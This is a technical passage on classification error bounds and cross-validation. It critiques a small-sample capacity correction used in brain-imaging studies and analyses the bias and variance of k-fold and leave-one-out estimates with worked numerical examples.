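So far the correction has been the same whether the training error is 0 or 0.4. That is wasteful, because rare errors vary less from sample to sample. Over samples of 200 cases, the observed error of a fixed rule has a standard deviation of 0.035 if R = 0.5 and of 0.010 if R = 0.02. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore also bounded the gap relative to √R, which is roughly proportional to this standard deviation when R is small:

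probability that some rule has (R − training error)/√R > t is at most 4 S(2n) exp(−nt²/4).

Write A for the ordinary correction from Vapnik's later form. Setting the right-hand side equal to delta gives t = 2A, so with probability at least 1 − delta every rule satisfies R − training error ≤ 2A√R. This is a quadratic inequality in √R, and solving it gives the relative-deviation bound:

R ≤ training error + 2A² + 2A √(A² + training error).

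When the training error is zero, the relative-deviation bound adds a correction of 4A², which shrinks like (ln n)/n, whereas A shrinks only like √((ln n)/n). With 3,000 cases and two features, A is 0.085, and the bound adds 0.029 to a training error of zero, 0.043 to one of 0.02, and 0.055 to one of 0.05. But it adds 0.092 to a training error of 0.20, which is more than the ordinary correction.

The relative-deviation bound is tighter than the ordinary bound exactly when the ordinary bound is below 0.25, because the gap limit 2A√R is smaller than A exactly when R is below one quarter. In the running example the ordinary bound cannot be that low, because A alone is 0.286. The relative-deviation correction there would be 0.467, and 0.327 even with no training errors. With two features, the relative-deviation bound cannot be tighter until there are about 270 cases, and at that size it is tighter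 only for a classifier with no training errors.

### Counting only the sample's own dichotomies

Brain-imaging studies often have one or two hundred scans and error rates well above zero, so these bounds are of little use to them. The usual alternative is cross-validation, but Górriz and colleagues point out that a small sample may contain hidden subgroups that random folds divide unevenly. If 100 patients consist of two equal subgroups, a random fold of ten contains four or fewer from a given subgroup 37 per cent of the time. They wanted a correction small enough to let researchers train on every scan and report the training error. They considered relative deviations but set them aside because those help only when error rates are extreme.

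In 2019 they proposed the shortcut questioned in the previous section. It replaces the number of listed rules with N, the number of dichotomies of the n observed cases, so the correction is √( (ln N + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) ). In the running example, N is 39,802 and the correction is 0.184, which lowers the bound on R from 0.486 to 0.384.

Górriz and colleagues work with classifiers that have d weights and no intercept. For 120 cases this gives

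| Weights, d | Dichotomies, N | Correction from the formula | Value they print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.124 | 0.1398 |
| 2 | 240 | 0.188 | 0.1879 |
| 3 | 14,282 | 0.229 | 0.2286 |

The second value matches theirs, and the third differs only slightly in the last digit. The first value doesn't match and looks like a mistake.

The paper compares these corrections with Vapnik's later form, which gives 0.414 for d = 2 and 120 cases. This comparison overstates the new formula's advantage, because the paper takes h = d + 1, which is right for classifiers with an intercept, but counts dichotomies without one. If we leave out the intercept and use the exact count in both formulas, Vapnik's form gives 0.297 and the new formula gives 0.188. The remaining difference arises because the new formula doesn't bring in a second sample.

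They are also wrong that assuming general position tightens the bound by reducing the number of dichotomies. Under that assumption, N is the growth function for n points, so the bound doesn't change.

### How much of the 2019 argument holds?

The previous section used the class of all functions to show that the union bound cannot rely on the sample's own dichotomies alone. Without the imagined second sample, the argument does not prove the inequality for linear classifiers, though the inequality may still be true.

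The capacity correction of 0.124 for 120 cases is guaranteed to hold for a linear classifier with one weight and no intercept. Apart from the useless rule with a weight of zero, such a classifier has only two possible rules. One predicts the first label for positive feature values, and the other predicts it for negative values. Both rules are fixed before the data are collected, so the union bound applies. This guarantee no longer holds when the classifier has two weights, or one weight and an adjustable threshold.

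The argument also works for any number of features if the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the features. Every rule then has R = 0.5, whatever it does outside the sample. We can also list the dichotomies from the features before tossing the coins, so the list doesn't depend on the labels. For 200 cases and two features, the best line's training error therefore falls below 0.5 − 0.184 = 0.316 in at most 5 per cent of samples.

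This makes the formula a valid test of whether a classifier has found any relationship between the features and the labels, provided that nobody used the labels to construct the features. The running example passes easily, because if the labels were coin flips, the probability that at least one line would make 40 or fewer errors would be at most 39,802 × exp(−36), or about 10⁻¹¹. But ruling out coin flips is a much weaker conclusion than R ≤ 0.384. To conclude that R ≤ 0.384, we need the inequality to hold for populations in which the features carry information, where R differs between rules and the sample does not reveal its values.

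For any fixed number of features, a theorem that Talagrand proved in 1994 implies that the 2019 inequality holds for every population once n is large enough. The theorem states that, for any class of finite VC dimension, the probability that some classifier in the class has a gap larger than t is at most exp(−2nt²) times a fixed power of nt², up to constants. At the margin given by the 2019 formula, nt² is only about as large as ln n, so Talagrand's extra factor is a power of ln n. The 2019 formula allows for a factor of N, which is a power of n and therefore grows faster. However, the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not show whether 200 cases are enough, and the formula was meant for small samples.

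One can also put the sample's own count into a bound legitimately, by a different route. This route uses Rademacher averages, which measure how well the class can match random signs attached to the cases. The proof brings in the second sample first and counts dichotomies only afterwards, so n points suffice. With standard constants the correction is

√( 2 ln N / n ) + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ),

which for the running example is 0.325 + 0.087 = 0.412. This is a proved bound, but it is looser than Vapnik's 0.286. At 200 cases, then, counting on n points instead of 2n brings no benefit by itself. The attractive value of 0.184 comes from combining the smaller count with Hoeffding's full exponent, and that combination is what lacks a proof at this sample size.

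### From a formula to maps of the brain

*Statistical Agnostic Mapping* (Gorriz, 2019) applies this formula to brain scans to find which of 116 standard regions differ between two groups of people. Each scan records a value for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. In each region, partial least squares combines the voxel values into a few scores that vary with the group labels. The scores from all the scans are then used to train a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide gap between the groups. The method adds the correction to the training error and marks the region as significant if the resulting worst-case accuracy is significantly better than one half.

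Gorriz considers several bounds. One of them is of the Rademacher kind and limits how far the trained rule's error can exceed that of the best rule in the class. Its main term is 8√(ln N / n), which for the running example is 1.84, so it is of no practical use. Vapnik's form is another. In the end Gorriz prefers the 2019 formula for its simplicity and writes it as

√( ((d − 1) ln(n + 1) + 2 + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) ).

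The 2 is probably a misprint for ln 2. The number of dichotomies is at most 2(n + 1)ᵈ⁻¹, whose logarithm contains ln 2. Gorriz also states that the correction is below 0.10 with 500 cases and two features, which is true with ln 2 (0.0995) but not with 2 (0.106).

One of the comparisons involves 188 people with Alzheimer's disease and 229 healthy controls. With a single score per region and no intercept, N is 2 and the correction for these 417 scans is 0.067. A support vector machine usually also fits an intercept, which sets the threshold. This increases N to 834 dichotomies and the correction to 0.108. Both figures allow a 5 per cent chance of failure in each region, so the chance of a failure somewhere in the map can be higher. To keep that chance to 5 per cent across all 116 regions, we add ln 116 to ln N, which raises the correction to 0.132. Neither change alone makes the bound useless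 at this sample size, but together they nearly double the correction.

Later studies call the approach "resubstitution with upper bound correction". *Machine learning in small sample neuroimaging studies* (Jimenez-Mesa, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) used it to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy controls by the length and depth of the folds in their brains. The researchers had 147 measurements on 58 patients and 56 controls, and balanced the groups to 112 people for the analysis. They calculated the correction with the 2019 formula and subtracted it from the training accuracy. The correction was 0.3695 for nine features and 0.2675 for four. Both values follow from the formula without an intercept, but their classifier has one, and including it would raise the four-feature correction to 0.294.

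Their results, which they averaged over 1,000 reshufflings of the data, show how far the corrected accuracy can depart from a test on other cases:

| Features given to the classifier | Training accuracy, corrected | Accuracy in 10-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine measurements chosen by significance tests | 34.4% | 66.3% |
| Four scores computed from all 147 measurements | 68.9% | 49.6% |

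The two methods rank the classifiers in opposite orders. With the four scores, accuracy on held-out people is no better than guessing, but the corrected accuracy, which is supposed to be a worst case, is 19 percentage points higher. The gap arises because partial least squares used the labels to compute the scores, and the correction counts only the ways of drawing a boundary once the scores are fixed, not the ways of choosing them.

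A linear classifier on four linear scores is also a linear classifier on the original 147 measurements. In that larger class, 112 people in general position can receive any labelling, so N is 2¹¹² and even the 2019 formula gives a correction of 0.600. Subtracting 60 points from the training accuracy of about 95.6 per cent leaves 35.6 per cent, which is no evidence that the classifier does better than chance. The missing second sample does not cause this failure, since Vapnik's form with d = 4 would also have left out the choice of scores.

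In *Unraveling the Autism Spectrum Heterogeneity*, Alcaide, Alvarez Illan and colleagues (2026) checked agnostic mapping without relying on cross-validation. They used 1,032 scans from 20 centres and compared groups of about 100 people a thousand times. Some comparisons were between autistic people and controls, and others were between two groups of controls, where any significant region is a false alarm. The method flagged one region, the right postcentral gyrus, in 27.2 per cent of the comparisons between controls. The nominal rate was 5 per cent, and a worst-case bound should keep the rate below that.

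Alcaide and colleagues suspect a trivial effect that runs through the whole dataset, and note that larger regions produce more false alarms. Voxel selection would also explain that pattern, because the software picks the 50 voxels in each region that differ most between the two groups before it computes a score, and a larger region offers more voxels to pick from. In the comparison between autistic people and controls, the same region came up 32.8 per cent of the time, and Alcaide and colleagues concluded that the data show no significant difference in any region.

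### A rigorous bound for the same kind of problem

In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) acknowledges that Hoeffding's inequality and similar inequalities do not automatically give a guarantee for a classifier fitted to the cases used to measure its error. Gorriz uses them only for comparison and checks by simulation how often they hold. As a conservative reference, Gorriz also includes a uniform bound for all linear classifiers, whose derivation uses the second sample.

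Gorriz uses the 1971 constants, which make the bound more conservative than it has to be. For 200 cases and two features, Gorriz reports an upper bound of 0.907 for a problem where the classifier makes almost no errors. The paper's formula would give a correction of 0.939, but the reported value uses the sum in Sauer's lemma, which is slightly smaller than the expression in the formula. Vapnik's later form, with the exact count, gives 0.286 for the same problem.

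The choice of constants also affects the conclusions. In one analysis, Gorriz classifies 282 brain scans as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease, using one of eight features at a time. The best feature has a training error of 0.277, for which the uniform reference gives a bound of 0.958. With Vapnik's later form, the exact count and the shift of 1/n, the correction is 0.205 and the bound is about 0.48. Allowing for the choice among eight features adds ln 8 to the numerator and raises the bound to 0.499, just below one half.

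Strictly, this calculation requires features defined without using these scans, but a neural network learned the eight features from the same scans, though it never saw the diagnoses. The bound would apply unchanged to a feature taken from an earlier study. A few hundred scans can therefore be enough for a fully proved capacity bound to show that a classifier does better than guessing, but only with one or two features and a training error well below one half.

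## What does k-fold cross-validation estimate?

People usually go on to use the rule trained on all the cases, which cross-validation never tests. How well the cross-validation estimate describes that rule depends on which error we want to know.

### Three possible targets

Let ĝ be the rule trained on all n cases, let ĝⱼ be the rule trained without fold j, and let (X, Y) be a new case. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, discuss three targets:

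Conditional error: R = P( ĝ(X) ≠ Y, given this sample )

Average error: r(n) = E[R], the mean over all samples of size n

Mean error of the tested rules: R̄ = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, where Rⱼ = P( ĝⱼ(X) ≠ Y, given this sample )

Someone about to use a particular rule wants R. A researcher comparing two learning procedures wants r(n), because a single lucky sample can favour the worse procedure. R̄ is of little practical interest but is convenient for proofs. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) point out that earlier results concern different targets. Austern and Zhou's 2020 theorem concerns average error, while the confidence interval that Bayle and colleagues published the same year covers R̄. An interval valid for one target need not be valid for another.

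### Smaller training sets make the estimate pessimistic

Take any case in fold j. The rule that labels it was trained on n(k − 1)/k other cases, so the chance of a mistake, averaged over samples, is r(n(k − 1)/k). This is true of every case, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the cases' errors depend on one another. Hence

E[cross-validation estimate] = r( n(k − 1)/k ).

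The estimate is unbiased for the average error at the smaller training size. More training cases usually lower the average error, so the estimate is usually too high for the rule trained on all n cases.

The size of the overestimate depends on the learning curve r(m), which gives the average error after training on m cases. Suppose the average error in the running example is 0.21 at 200 cases. The table compares a fast curve, r(m) = 0.19 + 4/m, with a slow one, r(m) = 0.11 + √(2/m).

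| Folds | Training cases | Expected estimate, fast curve | Expected estimate, slow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 160 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 180 | 0.212 | 0.215 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.2101 | 0.2103 |

For any curve of the form a + b/m, the bias is b/(n(k − 1)). Going from two folds to five cuts the bias by three quarters, and going from ten to 200 cuts it by only 0.002 in the example. With 40 cases instead of 200, the bias for the fast curve is 0.100 with two folds and 0.025 with five.

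*Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error* (Wang and Zou, 2021) reports the same pattern in simulations with 100 cases and a kernel support vector machine, which draws curved boundaries. Leave-one-out had almost no bias, and the bias grew as the number of folds fell. The choice of k can also affect the variance.

The form a + b/m suits a fixed number of features and a large sample, and it can be too optimistic elsewhere. Bates and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 features, where the best possible rule has an error of 0.225. The average error was 0.287, and ten-fold cross-validation gave 0.304 on average. If the excess of 0.062 over the best rule shrank like 1/m, the bias would be 0.062/9, or 0.007. The actual bias was 0.017. (Their text says at one point that the estimate is typically too low, which must be a slip,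 because their simulations of cross-validation show it too high.)

The bias can persist in large samples if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, study this setting for logistic regression with normally distributed features. They prove that the k-fold cross-validation estimate converges to the performance of a model with k/(k − 1) times as many features per case. With 40 features and 200 cases, for example, five-fold cross-validation estimates performance at 0.25 features per case instead of 0.20. Their result is for measures such as the squared error of the predicted probabilities, but the bias has the same cause, the smaller training set.

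### Burman's correction

In 1989 Burman proposed estimating this bias from the sample and subtracting it. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, write the corrected estimate as

cross-validation estimate + training error of ĝ − average error of ĝ₁, …, ĝₖ on all n cases.

The last two terms compare the final rule with the k tested rules on the same n cases, and their difference estimates how much the smaller training sets raise the error rate. Suppose five-fold cross-validation finds 43 errors in 200 cases, a rate of 0.215. The final rule mislabels 40 of the 200 cases, and the five tested rules mislabel 41 on average. The corrected estimate is 0.215 + 0.200 − 0.205 = 0.210.

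Some algebra gives an equivalent form that shows when the correction works:

training error of ĝ + ((k − 1)/k) × (average held-out error − average training error of the k rules).

The second bracket is the optimism of the tested rules. In the example, they make 162 errors in 5 × 160 = 800 classifications of their own training cases, so their average training error is 0.2025 and their optimism is 0.0125. Burman's correction multiplies this optimism by 4/5 and adds the result to the final rule's training error. If expected optimism is proportional to 1/m, this scaling is exact and the corrected estimate is unbiased for r(n).

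For one-nearest-neighbour classification, expected optimism doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In the earlier population where each label is +1 with probability 0.9, the average error is 0.18 at every sample size, so ordinary cross-validation has no bias. But every training error is zero, so the corrected estimate is (k − 1)/k times the ordinary one. With five folds it averages 0.144, so the correction introduces a large downward bias.

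Aghbalou and colleagues prove a guarantee for the corrected estimate, but it doesn't cover such procedures. It requires that removing one training case change the loss on any new case by at most about C/n, for some constant C. Zero-one loss can only change by a whole unit, so it can't meet this condition unless the rule never changes. The guarantee therefore covers smoother losses, such as the hinge loss that support vector machines minimise, but not the share of mislabelled cases.

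They also show that the uncorrected estimate can be far off even under this condition. In a penalised regression they construct, with 200 cases and a squared error of at most 5.3, the five-fold estimate is off by 0.36 to 0.45 on average. Five-fold cross-validation removes 40 cases at a time, which matters in this example even though removing one hardly does.

They used each estimate to choose the penalty of a support vector machine on eight datasets, with three, four and five folds. The corrected estimate led to a lower test loss in all 24 comparisons, though often by less than the estimated standard deviation. This supports using the corrected estimate to choose between models, but does not directly test whether it is closer to R.

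### Does the estimate follow the rule at hand?

Even without bias, cross-validation might be a poor guide to R. Some samples produce a better rule than others, but Bates and colleagues prove that, in one standard model, the cross-validation estimate doesn't tend to be lower for the samples that produce better rules.

Their model is a regression. The response is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, the procedure is ordinary least squares, and the loss is squared error. The proof takes three steps:

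1. Add any linear function of the features to all the responses. Every least-squares fit shifts by the same function, so the held-out prediction errors stay the same. The cross-validation estimate can therefore depend on the responses only through the residuals of the full fit, which are the parts of the responses that the fitted function leaves unexplained.
2. The conditional error depends only on how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones.
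3. In this model, once the features are given, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent. So the cross-validation estimate and the conditional error are independent too.

If a second laboratory measured new responses for cases with exactly the same features, its cross-validation estimate would predict the error of the first laboratory's rule as accurately as the first laboratory's own estimate does.

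The estimate can still track the part of the conditional error that depends on the features, but this part is small. With 100 cases, 20 normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1, the average error is 1.25. Formulas in the paper's proofs imply that the conditional error has a standard deviation of 0.091, while the part due to the features has a standard deviation of 0.010. The correlation between the estimate and the conditional error therefore can't exceed about 0.11. In a simulation of this size, that correlation was below 0.01, and the estimate's correlation with R̄ was 0.085. If the number of features grows in proportion to n, the correlation with the conditional error tends to zero, and cross-validation has a larger mean squared error as an estimate of R than as an estimate of r(n).

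For classification, the evidence comes only from simulations. Using logistic regression with a best possible error of 0.225, Bates and colleagues found a correlation that was small but larger than in the linear model, and estimates slightly closer to r(n) than to R. Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, also raised the correlation, to as much as 0.15 in ridge regression. They suggest, as intuition, that a regularised fit adapts less to the training cases and so leaves more fresh information in them.

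The distinction between R and r(n) matters less with few features. If d stays fixed while n grows, the difference between them shrinks faster than the sampling error of cross-validation. For two features and 200 cases, uncertainty about either target probably matters more than the difference between them.

Other methods have the same limitation. Bates and colleagues extend the theorem to bootstrap estimates and to a single split followed by retraining on all the cases. In their model, the theorem also applies to training error plus a fixed penalty, since training error depends only on the residuals. A capacity bound is valid for the conditional error, but it isn't necessarily lower for samples that happened to produce a better rule.

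### An estimator for one given rule

In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate the error of a single rule without retraining it. They split the sample once, train the rule that people will use on one part, and test it on the other. The held-out error is an unbiased but noisy estimate of this rule's error. To reduce the noise, they make many more random splits of the same sizes, train a rule on each, and combine the results. Wang and Zou's "honest" leave-one-out is a different method, for classifiers with tuned settings.

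They assume that the true errors of all these rules are draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². If the chosen rule's held-out error has sampling variance σ², the simpler of their two estimators is

( held-out error/σ² + average over all splits/τ² ) / ( 1/σ² + 1/τ² ).

Both variances come from the data. Suppose the chosen rule mislabels 8 of 40 held-out cases, an error rate of 0.20, so σ² is about 0.004, and the average error over all splits is 0.23. If the rules' true errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the chosen rule's own result gets 9 per cent of the weight and the estimate is 0.227. If the standard deviation is 0.06, the weight is 47 per cent and the estimate 0.216. The average gets more weight when the rules are about equally good because it then describes each of them well.

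Pan and colleagues tested this in simulations with 150 cases and 50 features, for squared error and for a ranking measure. The combined estimators were at least about as accurate as the better of the two estimators they combined. On bicycle-rental records, with 80 training cases and 220 held out, the mean absolute estimation error was 2,050 for the single split and 2,040 for the average over splits, compared with 1,925 and 1,940 for the two combined estimators. The true squared error was 17,665, so the gain is modest. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals was 89 to 95 per cent in the squared-error simulations and 85 to 93 per cent for the ranking measure.

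This does not contradict Bates and colleagues, because the estimator evaluates the chosen rule on cases that were not used to produce it. As with any held-out set, the drawback is that people must use the rule trained on the smaller part of the sample.

### When leaving a case out reveals its label

Leave-one-out has the smallest bias, but it can fail completely on a particular sample. Suppose 100 of the 200 labels are +1 and 100 are −1, with no relation to the features. The procedure ignores the features and always predicts the more common training label, so its R is 0.5. Leaving out a +1 case leaves 99 cases labelled +1 and 100 labelled −1, so the rule wrongly predicts −1. Leaving out a −1 case makes it wrongly predict +1. Every prediction is therefore wrong, and the leave-one-out estimate of the error is 1.00. Kohavi described this failure in 1995.

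The result is consistent with unbiasedness. If the labels are independent coin flips, 5.6 per cent of samples contain exactly 100 of each label, and the estimate for those samples is 1.00. In the other samples the rule always predicts the overall majority, and the estimate averages 0.47. The mean over all samples is exactly 0.5. An unbiased estimator can therefore be far from the true error in the one sample that a researcher has. If the researcher deliberately recruited 100 cases of each label, the estimate is always 1.00.

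Larger folds reduce the effect but do not remove it. If a fold has more +1 labels than −1 labels, its training set has more −1 labels, so the rule misclassifies most of the fold. With five random folds of 40, the estimated error averages about 0.56, an accuracy of 44 per cent compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The same problem can affect procedures that do use the features. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, note that the training set's share of +1 labels is always lower, by the same amount, when a +1 case is left out than when a −1 case is. Many procedures pull their predictions towards the average training label, so held-out +1 cases get slightly lower scores.

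They measured the effect on random data with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random +1 case scores higher than a random −1 case and should be 0.5 for random labels. Under leave-one-out, regularised logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and five-nearest-neighbours both averaged 0.48. The area is especially sensitive because it compares scores from different rules. When the features carry no signal, a tiny shift between rules can reverse the ranking.

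Their remedy is to remove one more training case at random, with the opposite label to the held-out case. Every training set then has the same label counts, and the area for logistic regression on random data returns to about 0.5. The change raised the median area on 49 public datasets from 0.74 to 0.81, and raised the area in four analyses based on published studies by between 0.005 and 0.021. The random data are the stronger evidence because the right answer is known for them, whereas a higher estimate on the other data is not necessarily more accurate.

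### Folds and hidden subgroups

Random folds can also divide subgroups unevenly, as in the earlier example of 100 patients in two subgroups of 50. Górriz and colleagues give the probability that a fold of ten contains exactly m members of a given subgroup as

C(50, m) × C(50, 10 − m) / C(100, 10).

For m = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 0.001, 0.007, 0.038, 0.113 and 0.211. These add up to the earlier figure of 37 per cent for four or fewer.

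More than half of this probability comes from folds that split four to six, which is not a serious imbalance. Uneven division affects small subgroups more. If only ten of the 100 patients belong to a subgroup, a fold of ten contains none of them 33 per cent of the time. Every patient is still held out exactly once, so the estimate includes the whole subgroup. But when a fold holds several members, they are all missing from the training set together. On average, the rule tested on a member has trained on 8.2 of the other nine, whereas it would have trained on all nine if each fold held one member. This makes the estimate more pessimistic for the subgroup than the size of the training set alone would make it.

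Górriz and colleagues simulated data in which a label covered three hidden clusters. They found that cross-validation estimates were above the true error, which they attribute to uneven folds. But they defined the true error as the error of a classifier trained on the whole simulated population. Classifiers trained on a few hundred cases would tend to have a higher error than that, however evenly the folds were divided.

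Uneven folds also make results hard to reproduce. *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?* (Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues, 2024) describes two laboratories that analyse the same data and get different accuracies because they drew different folds. Averaging the accuracy over many random divisions into folds reduces this disagreement, but not the variation from one sample to the next.

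### What stratification cures

Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same proportion of each label. With 100 cases of each label and five folds, each fold has 20 of each and each training set has 80 of each. The labels are then tied in every training set, and the majority rule's estimated error is 0.5, which is correct.

Stratification works only when the cases with each label divide evenly among the folds. Austin and colleagues held out five cases at a time from random data. When 20 per cent of the cases had the label +1, each fold could contain exactly one of them, and the area under the curve averaged 0.50. When 10 per cent or 50 per cent had that label, exact stratification was impossible and the area stayed below 0.45. Leave-one-out can't be stratified, because a fold of one case has only one label.

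Stratifying by label doesn't balance subgroups within a label across the folds. Researchers can also stratify by subgroup, such as hospital or scanner, but only if they have recorded it and each subgroup has enough members for every fold. Stratifying doesn't make the training sets any larger, so the bias from their size remains.

Stratification also does not correct a sample whose label proportions differ from the population's. Suppose a rule mislabels 30 per cent of patients and 10 per cent of healthy people. In a study with equal numbers of each, stratified folds give an error of 0.20, but in a population where 5 per cent are patients, the rule's error is 0.11.

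## How uncertain is a cross-validation estimate?

Suppose five-fold cross-validation in the running example finds 40 errors in 200 held-out predictions, so the estimated error rate is 0.20. The usual 95 per cent interval treats the 200 outcomes as independent. The standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the error rate, is then √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = 0.028, and the interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or 0.145 to 0.255.

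The outcomes are not independent, though. If one of the five rules is poor, it is more likely to mislabel each case in its fold, so errors within a fold tend to occur together. Errors in different folds are also linked, because any two of the rules share 120 of their 160 training cases, and the cases in each of their two folds help train the rule that labels the other. The usual standard error does not account for these links.

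### Why the sample cannot reveal its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, write out the variance with these links included. Let each fold contain m = n/k cases. By symmetry, every held-out error has the same variance σ², every pair of errors within a fold has the same covariance ω, and every pair from different folds has the same covariance γ. Adding up all the pairs gives

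variance of the estimate = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

In the example, σ² is 0.16 and the first term is 0.0008. The usual interval is based on that term alone. Suppose ω and γ are both 0.001, which is a correlation of only 0.006 between any two errors. There are so many pairs that the last two terms add 0.000995 and more than double the variance. The standard error becomes 0.042, and the usual interval of ±0.055 has 81 per cent coverage instead of 95. The usual interval can also be too wide, because γ can be negative, as low as −σ²/4 with five folds.

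The obvious remedy is to estimate ω and γ from the held-out errors. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on those errors gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every population. They argue that such a formula would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. If μ is the expected error, the sample supplies three averages of this kind:

- the squares of single errors, with mean σ² + μ²
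- products of two errors in the same fold, with mean ω + μ²
- products of two errors in different folds, with mean γ + μ²

The weights on these averages must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n to match the variance, and they must add up to zero to cancel μ². Those three weights add up to 1, so no such formula exists.

The variance of a cross-validation average is hard to estimate because we have only one such average. The spread of the errors around it doesn't show how far the average is from its expected value. Dividing the same cases into new folds doesn't help, because the new average is not independent of the old one. However, the theorem doesn't rule out estimators whose bias is small for well-behaved procedures.

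Bengio and Grandvalet also measured the three terms in simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, using least-squares regression with 30 features. γ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples, but its share shrank in large ones because every training set gave nearly the same fit. When they drew 5 per cent of the cases from a much wider distribution, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 training cases per coefficient.

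### A correction made for random splits

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed the best-known correction in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They designed it for Monte Carlo cross-validation, which draws many random splits instead of dividing the sample into folds, so a case can be held out several times or never.

Let S be the number of splits, s² the sample variance of their error rates, and ρ the correlation between the error rates of two splits. Since s² picks up only what differs between splits, the variance of their average is s² × (1/S + ρ/(1 − ρ)). Nadeau and Bengio set ρ equal to q, the share of cases held out. With p = 1 − q as the training share, the estimated variance is

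s² × (1/S + q/p).

Suppose we repeatedly split the 200 cases at random into 160 for training and 40 for testing, and every rule mislabels the same 40 of the 200. The error rates of the splits then have a standard deviation of about 0.057. After 100 splits, the uncorrected standard error is 0.0057, and more splits would bring it closer to zero without any new cases. The corrected standard error is 0.029, just above the standard error of 0.028 for 200 independent outcomes.

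People also apply this correction to k-fold cross-validation, where it fits less well because the test sets never overlap. With five folds it replaces a factor of 1/5 with 1/5 + 1/4, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. If ω and γ are zero, the resulting interval is 50 per cent too wide.

Even for random splits, ρ = q is only a guess. O'Connell and Speiser show that it becomes exact in large samples when the learning procedure minimises the same loss that cross-validation measures. Otherwise, the corrected variance can be too high or too low.

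### The two roles of each case

O'Connell and Speiser's main result is an exact formula for the variance at any sample size. The derivation starts from the fact that each case affects the estimate in two ways, when a rule labels it and when it helps train the rules that label other cases.

For a case Z, let a(Z) be the probability that a rule trained on other cases mislabels Z, minus the average of that probability over all cases. Let b(Z) be the change in a rule's expected out-of-sample error from having Z in its training set, multiplied by the size of that set. In k-fold cross-validation,

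estimate − average error = (1/n) × Σ [ a(Zᵢ) + b(Zᵢ) ] + remainder,

where the average error is for rules trained on n(k − 1)/k cases. Write V for the variance of a, T for the variance of b, and C for their covariance. The variance of the estimate is then

(V + T + 2C)/n + terms for the joint effects of two or more cases.

None of the joint terms is negative, and for stable procedures their sum shrinks faster than 1/n. The usual standard error accounts for V/n but leaves out (T + 2C)/n. C can be positive when, for example, some labels are recorded wrongly, because rules tend to get those cases wrong and training on them makes the rules worse.

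T and C vanish in large samples if the procedure's limiting rule minimises the loss that cross-validation reports. Near that minimum, changing the rule slightly has almost no effect on its expected loss, so it hardly matters which cases were in the training set. For example, if logistic regression describes the population correctly, its boundary approaches the best possible one, and the usual standard error is nearly right for a large sample. But if the true boundary is curved and the fitted one is straight, the line that logistic regression approaches need not be the line with the lowest error rate, and T and C can remain at any sample size.

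T + 2C can make up much of the leading term of the variance. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a smoothing method and scored it with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. In that simulation, T + 2C made up 45 per cent of the leading term.

### Why the leading term does not depend on k

Using more folds increases the overlap between training sets, which people often warn raises the correlation and therefore the variance. But each case also becomes a smaller part of each training set, and its total weight in training stays the same. With 200 cases and five folds, each case is used to train four rules. Each rule accounts for one fifth of the estimate, and the case is 1/160 of each training set, so its total weight is 4 × 1/5 × 1/160 = 1/200. The weight is also 1/200 with ten folds (9 × 1/10 × 1/180) and with leave-one-out (199 × 1/200 × 1/199).

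Each case also has a weight of 1/200 in testing, because cross-validation holds it out exactly once. The leading term is therefore (V + T + 2C)/n for every k, as long as V, T and C settle to the same values at the training sizes being compared. They may settle to different values if the analyst chooses a penalty for the full sample size and keeps it for the smaller training sets.

Random splits lack this balance. After ten random splits of 160 to 40, about 11 per cent of the cases have never been held out, while others have been held out four times or more. O'Connell and Speiser calculate the cost as

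(1/(nS)) × ( (p/q) V + (q/p) T − 2C ).

For ten such splits, the first part alone adds 40 per cent to V/n. Two rounds of five-fold cross-validation also train ten rules but avoid this increase.

### Sampling variance and split noise

The variance also divides in another way. Sampling variance is what would remain if we averaged the estimate over every possible division of the sample into folds. Split noise is the variation between those divisions for a fixed sample. Repeating k-fold cross-validation R times with new random folds gives

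variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one division)/R.

The spread of results across 100 repeats of cross-validation measures only the split noise. For k-fold cross-validation with a stable procedure, split noise is a small part of the total noise, so an interval based on that spread is far too narrow.

Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to hold out each case on its own. Its variance is the sampling variance for training sets of n − 1 cases. So no choice of k gives a lower variance than leave-one-out if sampling variance does not rise with the size of the training set. O'Connell and Speiser expect that condition to hold for ordinary procedures, because individual cases usually affect a rule more when there are fewer of them. Under a further condition on how pairs of cases interact, they show that, for a fixed number of training runs, a single division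 with as many folds as possible is better than repeated divisions with fewer folds.

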